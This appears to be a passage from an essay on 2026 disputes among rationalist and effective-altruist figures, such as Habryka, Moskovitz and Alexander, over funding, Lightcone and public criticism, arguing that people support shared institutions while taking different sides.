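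Critics who see a funder as an opponent usually try to turn other people against it, but Habryka was also trying to change Moskovitz's mind. He wrote that his failure to do so was "crucial evidence that I care a lot about". When Moskovitz said he would try to reduce the chilling effect of his decisions, Habryka thanked him and offered to pass on examples. This looks like an argument between colleagues, but it does not show that the two belonged to the same group, since MIRI also tries to persuade senators without belonging to their parties. In the same discussion, Habryka said he hoped to maintain "good trade relationships" with Moskovitz, a phrase one might use about a neighbour rather than a fellow member.

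Alexander's behaviour is harder to reconcile with two separate camps. In April 2026 he defended effective altruists and Anthropic's leaders against Bensinger, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* he had promoted Lightcone's fundraiser and praised Lightcone for doing the hard work behind many of the rationalist community's resources. Shlegeris joined the April argument partly to defend Open Philanthropy's former researchers, and Habryka lists him among the people who have given to Lightcone or recommended it. People take different sides depending on the subject, and people on both sides support the same institutions.

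When Chen told Habryka that the fight with Alexander had seemed "really dumb", Habryka answered that he could not accept a culture that protects powerful people from being accused of making the world worse. He expected to look back on much of his recent behaviour as foolish, though he did not know which parts. He also thought public fights were a pretty good way of working things out. Chen agreed that some had been useful, and said Habryka's argument about Coefficient Giving had helped him understand the field. By July, Habryka and Alexander were both evaluators for Lightcone Commons.
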